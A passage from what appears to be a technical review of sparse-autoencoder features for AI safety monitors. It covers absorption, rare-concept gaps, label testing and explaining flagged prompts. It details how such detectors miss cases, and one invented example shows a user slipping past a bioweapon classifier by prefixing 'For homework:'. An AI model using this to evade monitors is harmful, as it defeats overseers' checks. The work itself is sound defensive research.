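$$\text{share unexplained outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{share unexplained overall}}{1-w}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall figure understated the error in the rest of the activation by a factor of about 890, so an SAE could score almost perfectly and still miss a third of the rest.

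The dominant direction also takes up active features. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one feature or with many that each point partly along it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between these solutions. In SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, leaving almost none to represent the token's meaning.

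Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models tested.

Better reconstruction had little effect on classification accuracy. The researchers trained classifiers with 20 features on four tasks involving sentiment, emotion and news topics. For every model, the remedy changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, with changes on single tasks ranging from −2.44 to +3.13 points. None of these tasks involves a rare harm, so the effect on safety detectors could be larger. Still, massive activations seem more likely to mislead someone choosing a dictionary than to make a detector miss many cases.

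Detectors that use Qwen-Scope may need more care, because its developers removed extreme activations from the training data. When Delisle and Tan included such activations in the evaluation, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall share. Dropping the most extreme 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested reduced the ratio to about 1.03. Anyone using maximum pooling with these dictionaries should probably drop the same tokens, since a single token unlike anything in the SAE's training data could set the maximum for many features.

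### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Even if an SAE rebuilds an activation perfectly, the information may not be in the feature where a person would look for it. One reason is feature splitting, in which several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. For example, a mathematics feature might split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". A classifier that uses only one of these features misses the words that the other detects, but using both avoids this loss.

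Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists and usually works. Suppose that a model represents weapons by a direction $w$ and firearms by a direction $g$. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, and a token about firearms has the activation $w+g$. Two dictionaries can rebuild it exactly:

| Feature directions | Strength of weapons feature | Strength of firearms feature | Sum of strengths |
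|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ and $g$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $w$ and $(w+g)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary because it needs only one active feature. Its firearms feature has absorbed the weapons direction, so its weapons feature is inactive on text about firearms.

If 30% of the weapons cases involve firearms, the weapons feature's recall can't exceed 70%. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help, because the feature is zero on those cases, as it is on harmless text. A linear probe along $w$ would measure 1 in every weapons case. A feature classifier can catch the firearms cases by including the firearms feature, but it will learn to do so only if its training examples mention firearms. The problem is smaller for a long text than for a single token, since the weapons feature may be active elsewhere in the text.

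Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four known features. A general feature occurred in 25% of the activations, and a specific one occurred in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four correctly.

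One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to recognise words starting with "s". It had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature was only weakly aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S", but the feature was about five times as strong as the general feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

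To check that the model used this information, the team set the "short" feature to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. This reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. The team then removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed along the probe. Zeroing the rest of the feature had no significant effect, so the removed part had been supplying the first letter.

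Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and none matched the linear probe at recognising first letters. In SAEs with fewer active features per token, first-letter features tended to have high precision but low recall. Absorption was more common in those SAEs and in SAEs with larger dictionaries.

The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the general features are completely inactive and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since any common word can have its own feature that takes over representing the first letter. The rate for weapons or deception could be quite different.

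Training an SAE for longer probably won't solve this. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in their toy setting, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the properties of an optimal dictionary. In that theory, a dictionary recovers features reliably if turning one feature off doesn't change how strongly the others can activate. The weapons example violates this condition because text that isn't about weapons can't be about firearms.

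### Matryoshka SAEs

If the ordinary objective rewards absorption, a different objective might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes an SAE that contains several nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The smallest dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own, the next one may add more features, and so on. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all the sizes:

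$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

In the weapons example, suppose the smallest dictionary has the weapons feature but not the firearms feature. For the activation $w+g$, leaving the weapons feature inactive gives a squared error of 2, while activating it at strength 1 reduces the error to 1. Training therefore favors keeping the weapons feature active on firearms, and the firearms feature in a larger dictionary only has to add $g$. In a toy model based on the one from Chanin and colleagues, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general feature, but a Matryoshka SAE didn't.

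Matryoshka SAEs also helped on Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results from SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. They were usually best or close to best at classification with a few features, and larger dictionaries did at least as well as smaller ones. However, training them takes more computation, and the nested objective doesn't ensure that two training runs find the same features.

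Smith and colleagues considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging sign, even as they scaled back their own SAE research. Matryoshka SAEs have the best evidence of the known remedies for absorption. But the benchmark results compare SAE designs with one another, and a Matryoshka SAE could beat other SAEs and still do worse than a linear probe on a safety task.

### Missing features for rare concepts

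A dictionary may also lack a feature for a rare concept. The loss is an average over all training tokens, so a feature's value depends on both how often it helps and how much. A feature that reduces the squared error by 10 on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.00001. A feature that reduces it by 0.01 on one token in a hundred lowers the average by 0.0001, ten times as much. If there is room for only one, the loss is lower with the common feature, even if the rare one represents a dangerous chemical.

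Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, express this as a theorem. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms, and that only a few are active in each text. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active. With the atoms ordered from most to least common, a near-optimal dictionary of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ if

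$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, the atom must be common compared with all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary put together.

The number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows more slowly than the dictionary. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, for example, that number grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so doubling it would take a dictionary four times as large. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but rare atoms remain the least certain to be recovered.

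The problem is serious for safety because harmful content makes up little of an ordinary training set. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a low-frequency domain and note that researchers still didn't know which SAEs produce the most detailed safety features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with a training method that sets target frequencies for its features. The method recovered all the true features when the targets covered the right range of frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets didn't.

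The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on more text from the relevant domain, so that rare concepts appear more often. *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a published collection of SAEs with 65,536 features each, takes this approach. Half of its training text is general, and the other half pairs prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with the target model's responses. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe methods that sample specialised text more heavily or give more weight to badly reconstructed examples, and report that these improve access to rare concepts.

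The evidence that domain text improves detectors is mixed. Anthropic's biology text and Dugan and colleagues' task text each helped on some test sets but not others. Chat data helped more clearly in the DeepMind study, but chat is a broad category rather than a rare harm. Developers also have to know which harms to look for when they choose domain text, which weakens one of the main arguments for a method that learns without labels.

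### Concepts that are not single directions

SAEs and linear probes both assume that a concept has one direction. Some concepts may instead occupy a plane or a curved surface in activation space. Colours and dates are likely examples, because their values form a continuous range or a cycle. An SAE can represent such a concept only with several features, each covering part of the range.

Suppose the activations for one kind of harmful request lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero in some plane, while those for harmless requests are zero in that plane. The SAE has three features in the plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature is positive on only half of the circle, so a detector that uses just one misses at least half of the harmful requests if they are spread evenly. The sum of the three feature strengths is between 0.87 and 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless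 one, so a detector that uses the sum separates them perfectly.

A linear probe fails on a concept whose examples lie around a circle, because any direction that gives a positive value on one side of the circle gives a negative value on the other. A feature classifier could do better, but it would lose this advantage if it were limited to too few features or trained on examples from only one part of the circle.

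Peng and colleagues found small sets of features that together reproduce the curved arrangement of dates and colours, so an SAE doesn't necessarily lose such concepts. Linear probes in the DeepMind study detected harmful intent almost perfectly, which suggests that curvature was not the main problem there. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent from the activation.

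### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but it may also split and absorb more of the common ones. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that this trend eventually reverses. With very little room, a dictionary learns one feature for a whole family of concepts. With more room, it learns features that each combine the general concept with a specific one, so no single feature covers the whole family. With enough room, it learns the general and specific features separately.

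The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. For words starting with "a", the general feature had the following recall on words with three particular beginnings:

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
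| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature failed at the intermediate size and recovered at the largest. For both general and specific concepts, the average results for letters, places and biological species were also best at one of the two largest sizes.

However, the largest dictionaries also had four times as many active features per text as the small ones. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same number, the failure at intermediate sizes disappeared. Allowing more active features may therefore reduce absorption more than enlarging the dictionary does, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise got better classifiers from dictionaries with more active features, though the features in such dictionaries tend to be harder to describe.

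The theory also suggests that features change less as dictionaries grow than is commonly thought. About 70% of the feature directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15%.

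These results don't yet settle the question for monitoring, because an embedding model summarises a whole text, while the detectors in most safety studies use activations for individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

### Differences between training runs

SAE training starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 features shared only 30% of them. For a much smaller model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42%, and across nine runs,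 about 35% of the features appeared in only one run.

Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A dictionary can therefore lack a concept by chance, even if the SAE could have learned it. Published dictionaries may not show this variation, because they can share a random seed. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

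The 30% and 70% figures can both hold if dictionaries agree on common concepts and differ on rare ones. Peng and colleagues started from the features of a small dictionary, which should be the most common ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries in full. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The studies also used different kinds of models and different matching rules. Disagreement on rare concepts would be a problem for safety detectors, because the concepts they need are often rare.

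In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation than to broader ideas. Removing them from the reconstruction barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This suggests that a typical detector loses little when the unstable features change. But prediction loss is averaged over ordinary text, so removing a feature that matters only for a rare harm would also barely change it.

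Unstable features may also be less arbitrary than they look individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs covered similar regions of activation space, even though their directions didn't match. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had recovered the plane but represented it with different directions across runs. A classifier that includes all the features in such a region could work equally well in every run, even though the individual features and their labels would change.

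With more training, the share of unstable features fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. L1 SAEs had under 1% unstable features, but they explained about 83% to 86% of the variation, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAE. Choosing L1 SAEs for their consistency would therefore leave more of the activation in the reconstruction error.

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variation as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable features. For rare harms, though, choosing the most reproducible features could discard the ones a detector needs. It may be better to search the full pool using labelled examples, then test the chosen features on new data because a larger pool contains more features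 that fit the examples by chance.

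## How features get their labels and how the labels are tested

Training an SAE produces a direction for each feature, which then has to be labelled separately. Dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models do it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with the open model Llama 3.1 or 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. The group also found that the models' labels were similar to ones people wrote. But a label can sound right and still be a poor guide to when the feature is active, so researchers need to test it.

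### From activations to a scored label

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, record the feature's strength at each token, and pick texts on which it is strong, weak or inactive. Smith and colleagues use the texts with the strongest activation, some from each lower level, and a random selection with none. A language model then reads these examples and writes a short description, such as "instructions for building a bomb".

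A second model tests the description by using it to predict the feature's activity on texts that the first model didn't see. In a simulation test, the second model rates each token or text, for instance from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and the feature's actual activation strengths.

In a detection test, the second model only has to pick out the texts on which the feature is active. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, scores this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

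$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $FN$ count the active texts that the model picks and misses, and $FP$ and $TN$ count the inactive texts that it picks and leaves out. Guessing scores about 0 and a perfect selection scores 1. Shen accepts a label that scores at least 0.7, which allows up to three mistakes with ten active and ten inactive texts.

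Labels can be scored in many other ways, so scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* alone introduces five scoring methods.

### A label that fits only the strongest texts

The choice of test texts can decide whether a label passes. Suppose that an invented feature has the label "instructions for building a bomb", and that two detection tests use these numbers of texts:

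| Feature strength | Subject of the texts | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Building a bomb | 10 | 4 |
| 4 to 7 | Demolition and mining | 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | Fireworks and "explosive growth" | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | Unrelated subjects | 10 | 10 |

The second model knows only the label, so it picks the texts about building a bomb. In the easy test these are exactly the ten active texts, and the label scores 1. In the harder test the model finds only four of the ten active texts, and the label fails:

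$$\frac{4 \times 10 - 0 \times 6}{\sqrt{4 \times 10 \times 10 \times 16}} = \frac{40}{80} = 0.5$$

"Explosions" would have been a better label, because a reviewer who sees the original label next to an alarm would expect the user to be making a bomb, when the user may have asked about a quarry. Weak activations can matter a lot in a classifier, as they did in Anthropic's simplified decision tree for bioweapon prompts.

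### What the score leaves out

We can treat a feature as a detector for its own label. Its precision is the share of active texts that fit the label, which was only 40% in the harder test above. Its sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature is active. The usual tests barely measure sensitivity. They choose inactive texts at random, and random texts are rarely about bombs, so a feature that missed half of all bomb-making instructions could still get a perfect score.

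Testing sensitivity requires texts that fit the label, whether or not the feature is active on them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write such texts. One feature's existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature was active only on "can't", not on "won't" or "don't".

Weng and colleagues found a similar gap in a safety setting. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and identified three features that mostly tracked its recognition of adult content. When asked about onlyfans.com, the model confidently described an adult site, yet all three features were nearly inactive. Other features may have represented the site, as would happen with feature absorption, or the model may have associated the site only weakly with explicit material. Either way, an inactive "pornography" feature doesn't show that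 a text is unrelated to pornography.

Averaging scores over a dictionary creates a different problem, because rare features count as much as common ones. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a small group of features rebuilds the entire activation and each of the others recognises one particular pair of words. Suppose that 96,000 word-pair features each score 0.9 and the remaining 4,000 features score 0. The plain average is 0.86, which looks excellent. The team's alternative weights each feature's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which the feature is active:

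$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If one word-pair feature and 2,000 of the unreadable features are active on a typical token, the weighted average is below 0.001. That average is closer to what someone finds when they look up the active features for an ordinary sentence.

Real dictionaries are much less extreme, but the weighting still changed the team's results. Readability drops as more features are active per token, but this showed up only in the weighted averages. Within each SAE, features that were active more often tended to have worse labels. The team then changed the JumpReLU training penalty to discourage features active on more than about 10% of tokens. This largely removed them with little loss in reconstruction quality, and the weighted scores mostly improved. The researchers weren't sure this was real progress, because training may have split each unreadable feature into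 several rarer ones that are just as unreadable.

A label can also predict its own feature's activity well but fit other features equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test for such "descriptive collisions", and they count evidence for a label as strong only if the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Shen estimates that about 15% of the accepted labels in *SAE-Audit* are near-duplicates. For example, a classifier in that paper predicts whether clinical trials will end early, and two of its features are labelled "mentions specific drug names or drug classes" and "mentions specific drug names or drug combinations". The first multiplies the odds of early termination by 0.65 and the second by 0.80. The two features are active on different sets of trials, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the labels how they differ.

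A label based on the texts that activate a feature may not predict how the feature affects the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". The model normally gave these disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Strengthening the feature should have produced more of them, but at a high enough setting they disappeared. At an intermediate setting, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in a Gemma model produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as a collective "we".

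The researchers also suppressed the disclaimer feature together with two features for philosophy of mind and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholders. Their strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they changed the activations by the same amount in random directions. Nothing in the three labels suggests that the model needs these features to write recipes or repair instructions.

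These interventions were large compared with the activations, so they may reveal little about how the model normally operates. They also don't affect a detector's recall, because a detector only reads feature strengths. But the results mean a reviewer shouldn't treat a label as a prediction of what the model is about to write.

### Checks against chance

Language models are good at finding a theme in almost any set of examples, so some labels would score well even if SAEs had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on ordinary models from the open Pythia family and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random models got similar label scores and reconstructed activations about as well.

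A likely explanation for this result is that a random model, although it hasn't learned any concepts, still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "anthrax", and "the word anthrax" is then an accurate label. High average scores therefore don't show that features represent anything the model learned. A detector built on single-word features would work like a keyword filter but use more compute, so it would be useful to also measure how abstract the features are, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

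As a control, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the SAE instead of the language model. If random directions also get good labels, the SAE's training can't be what makes its features readable.

Shen made this comparison in November 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and descriptions of clinical trials. It included an SAE's 65,536 features, the same number of random directions, and the activation's 4,096 individual entries, which Shen calls neurons. For each set, Shen trained a classifier to predict a trial's outcome or size, had a language model label the features the classifier selected, and tested the labels on new texts. As in the invented bomb example, the standard test used texts on which the feature was most active, and the harder test used texts covering the whole range from weak to strong activation.

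| Prediction task | Type of feature | Number labelled | Passed standard test | Passed harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion | SAE features | 162 | 46% | 25% |
| Trial completion | Activation entries | 92 | 25% | 7% |
| Trial completion | Random directions | 162 | 20% | 4% |
| Trial size | SAE features | 107 | 38% | 16% |
| Trial size | Activation entries | 28 | 18% | 7% |
| Trial size | Random directions | 107 | 16% | 7% |

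On trial completion, SAE features passed the harder test about six times as often as random directions. On trial size, the advantage was smaller, and the difference between SAE features and activation entries could be due to chance because there were only 28 activation entries. Even for the SAE, at least three-quarters of the labels failed the harder test. One in five random directions passed the standard test, so passing it is fairly weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

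The comparison also favours the SAE because its classifier could choose only from features whose labels had passed an earlier test, while the other two classifiers had no such restriction. Only 1,772 of the 11,082 SAE features in that earlier test (16%) had passed. The tests used different texts, so we can't compare this 16% directly with the 20% for random directions, but the gap would probably be smaller without the earlier selection.

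All of the SAE features had passed an earlier test, but fewer than half passed the new one, which gave each feature a new label and used new texts. Some probably passed the first time by luck, because the earlier test used only twelve passages and kept the better of two candidate labels.

Another of Shen's experiments avoids both the selection and the automated labels. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergies, in the entry criteria of 1,000 clinical trials. Shen used half of the trials to choose the best feature for each attribute and the other half to test it. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for activation entries. This is better evidence that SAE training finds recognisable concepts, at least in clinical text and at one layer of one model.

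The readability of the features made little difference to prediction. The classifier on random directions, whose labels nearly all failed, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on completed and terminated trials) of 62.9%. The SAE classifier had 64.8%, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Labelling with feedback from the model

Most labels come from a single reading of the examples, with no chance to correct a wrong guess. SAGE adds experiments in which GPT-5 proposes several explanations for a feature and writes a sentence that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right. The system runs the sentence through the model and the SAE, and GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation based on how strongly the feature activates. SAGE found, for example, that "He turned the lock on the door" doesn't activate a feature about locks in computer code.

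Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the labelling method of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, using GPT-5 for both. They tested ten features at each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature at more than half of its highest strength on the original examples. Averaged across layers and models, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths on unseen texts differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method. SAGE may have improved generative accuracy more because its experiments are similar to the test for it.

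A feature can also get a high generative accuracy just by being active on everything. When Shen scored features on passages written for a different feature's label, random directions and activation entries still had accuracies of 36% to 66%. SAE features had only 2% to 4%, but a frequently active one could still have an inflated score. Shen prefers to compare a feature's strength on passages written for its own label with its strength on passages written for other labels.

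*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar feedback to train a labelling model that takes the feature's direction as input instead of example texts. The model learns the basic task from existing Neuronpedia labels, then proposes several labels for each feature. Another language model writes texts to match each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. The labelling model is then trained to favour high-scoring labels over plausible ones whose texts activate the feature less. The researchers repeat the procedure once with the improved model.

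One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a Neuronpedia label about coding syntax and web development, but a text written from that label didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart programming language and several of its standard terms, and a text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any of the original examples.

Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, had an average generative accuracy of 27% across six combinations of model and layer. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, whichever did better in each case, averaged 43%, and SAEExplainer's averaged 49%. Using a stronger language model was therefore enough to get most of the improvement over the default labels. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* also tests competing explanations with new prompts, and reports improvements on Gemma 2 models over labels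 written from a single reading.

SAEExplainer's training score uses only the strongest activation, which is a weakness for review. A label that describes one reliable trigger can get the highest score even if it ignores everything else that activates the feature. Such a label improves sensitivity, because texts that match it activate the feature, but it may not improve precision. For the bomb feature above, "instructions for building a bomb" could easily score higher than "explosions".

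### Labelled safety features

Weng and colleagues used automated labelling to build a database of 1,758 safety-related features from five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find candidates, the team wrote pairs of texts that were as similar as possible, except that only one contained the sensitive concept, and looked for features that were active mainly on the text containing it.

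Scoring a label by predicting the feature's strength on every token requires a model to generate a lot of text. The team instead divided each text into eight segments and had a model predict only whether the feature was active in each. This cut the generated text by about 55%, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with token-by-token scores.

The quality of the labels depended heavily on the model that wrote them:

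| Labelling model | Average correlation | Labels above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

The researchers treat 0.2 as the minimum for a label that people can interpret. This is a low threshold, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a feature's activity, and even 0.33 accounts for about 11%. The scores are similar to those in earlier work, and a label can name the right topic but still have a low correlation because it is wrong about which tokens activate the feature. Still, a reviewer should treat a label with a score this low as a hint about the topic, not as a description of what the feature detects.

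At one layer, an SAE with 200 active features per token yielded more safety features than one with 20 (1,160 versus 366), but their average correlation was lower (0.29 versus 0.37). An SAE with 2,000 active features yielded none. Covering many specific harms may therefore mean accepting less reliable labels. The database covers only topics of conversation, and Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, among the concerns still to be added.

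### Are neurons already readable?

Researchers use SAEs because they assume individual neurons are too hard to interpret. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is presumably one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. If that estimate is right, a monitor could use neurons directly, with no SAE to train and no reconstruction error.

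The estimate differs greatly from earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and modern models. An experiment with InceptionV1, an older image model, supports the second explanation. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after researchers improved the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same.

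Cammarata also reinterprets neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. During training, a neuron can acquire new triggers, each related to an older one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic.

Shen's results show that activation entries are hard to label, but they are hardly evidence against Cammarata's argument, which concerns the model's own processing units, such as the neurons in MLP layers. Only 25% of Shen's "neurons" passed the standard test and 7% the harder one, but these were entries of the residual stream, and there is no special reason for those entries to represent concepts. MLP neurons have a special role individually because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The earlier selection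 in favour of SAE features makes Shen's comparison even less informative.

The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with a test score either. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would count these as related offshoots, but in the harder test a model given only the label "Titanic" would probably fail to predict these weak responses. Both claims could therefore be true, since most neurons could have a recognisable theme even if most short labels fail to predict when they are active.

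A fair comparison would label MLP neurons, random directions and SAE features from the same layer in the same way, without selecting any in advance, and test the labels on texts across the full range of activation strengths. For monitoring, those texts should include both harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, since a reviewer needs to be able to distinguish the two using the labels.

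## Explaining a flagged case and the classifier behind it

Linear probes usually detect at least as well as SAE features, so the main reason to use SAE features is that a person can read them. A reviewer may want to know which concepts were active in a flagged text, which of them drove the score, or what the classifier has learned in general. A list of active features shows only which concepts were active, but it is easy to mistake for an explanation of the score.

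### Three questions about one message

Take the invented bioweapon classifier again, with its constant of −4 and its threshold of 0.9. It flags the message "How does anthrax spread through air?" with a score of 0.95. Suppose that the dictionary also has a feature for questions, to which the classifier gives no weight:

| Feature label | Strength in the message | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
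| Questions | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous pathogens | 5 | 0.8 | +4 |
| Spread through air | 3 | 1.0 | +3 |
| Schoolwork | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The reviewer sorts the features by strength to find which concepts were active. The questions feature ranks first, although it had no effect on the score. To find what drove the score, the reviewer sorts the features by their contribution to it instead. The features for dangerous pathogens and spread through air then rank first.

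To find out what the classifier has learned, the reviewer reads its weights. The schoolwork feature is inactive in this message, but its weight is negative, so a user could add "For homework:" and lower the score to 0.73, below the threshold. Someone who reads only flagged messages may never discover this, because messages that exploit it aren't flagged.

Contributions can mislead too. Suppose the classifier has another feature that is active at strength 10 on every chat message, with a weight of 0.5, and that the constant is −9 instead of −4. Every score stays the same, but this feature now makes the largest contribution, +5, and tells the reviewer nothing about the message. Subtracting the feature's average strength on ordinary messages, $\bar z_i$, solves the problem:

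$$c_i = w_i\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

The always-active feature now contributes 0. The formula also assigns a contribution to unusually inactive features, which a list of active features leaves out.

### A probe that decides and features that explain

Rahman turned the recommendation to detect with probes and explain with features into a two-stage design called InterpGuard. A linear probe on raw activations screens every prompt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. The system runs the SAE only on prompts that the probe flags, takes the most active features, and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia. This keeps the better detector and avoids most of the computation needed to run the SAE.

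As evidence that the explanations work, Rahman reports that 98% of harmful samples had a safety concept among their ten most active features. Rahman's summary gives no matching figure for harmless samples, so we can't tell how informative this is. If each of the ten features had an independent 10% chance of counting as a safety concept, 65% of samples would have at least one, harmful or not. If the chance were about one in three, 98% would.

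Reviewers most need a comparison with harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. These prompts are often about alarming subjects, as when a nurse asks about overdoses, so they probably have safety concepts among their top features too. Suppose half of the flagged prompts are harmful, and a safety concept appears among the top features of 98% of the harmful ones and 90% of the false alarms. Seeing a safety concept would then raise the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful only from 50% to 52%.

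There is also a more basic problem, which is that the active features may have nothing to do with the probe's decision. An activation $x$ is the sum of the decoder's constant, the active features' directions multiplied by their strengths, and the reconstruction error $e$. A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ therefore has the score

$$w\cdot x + b = (w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b) + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot e$$

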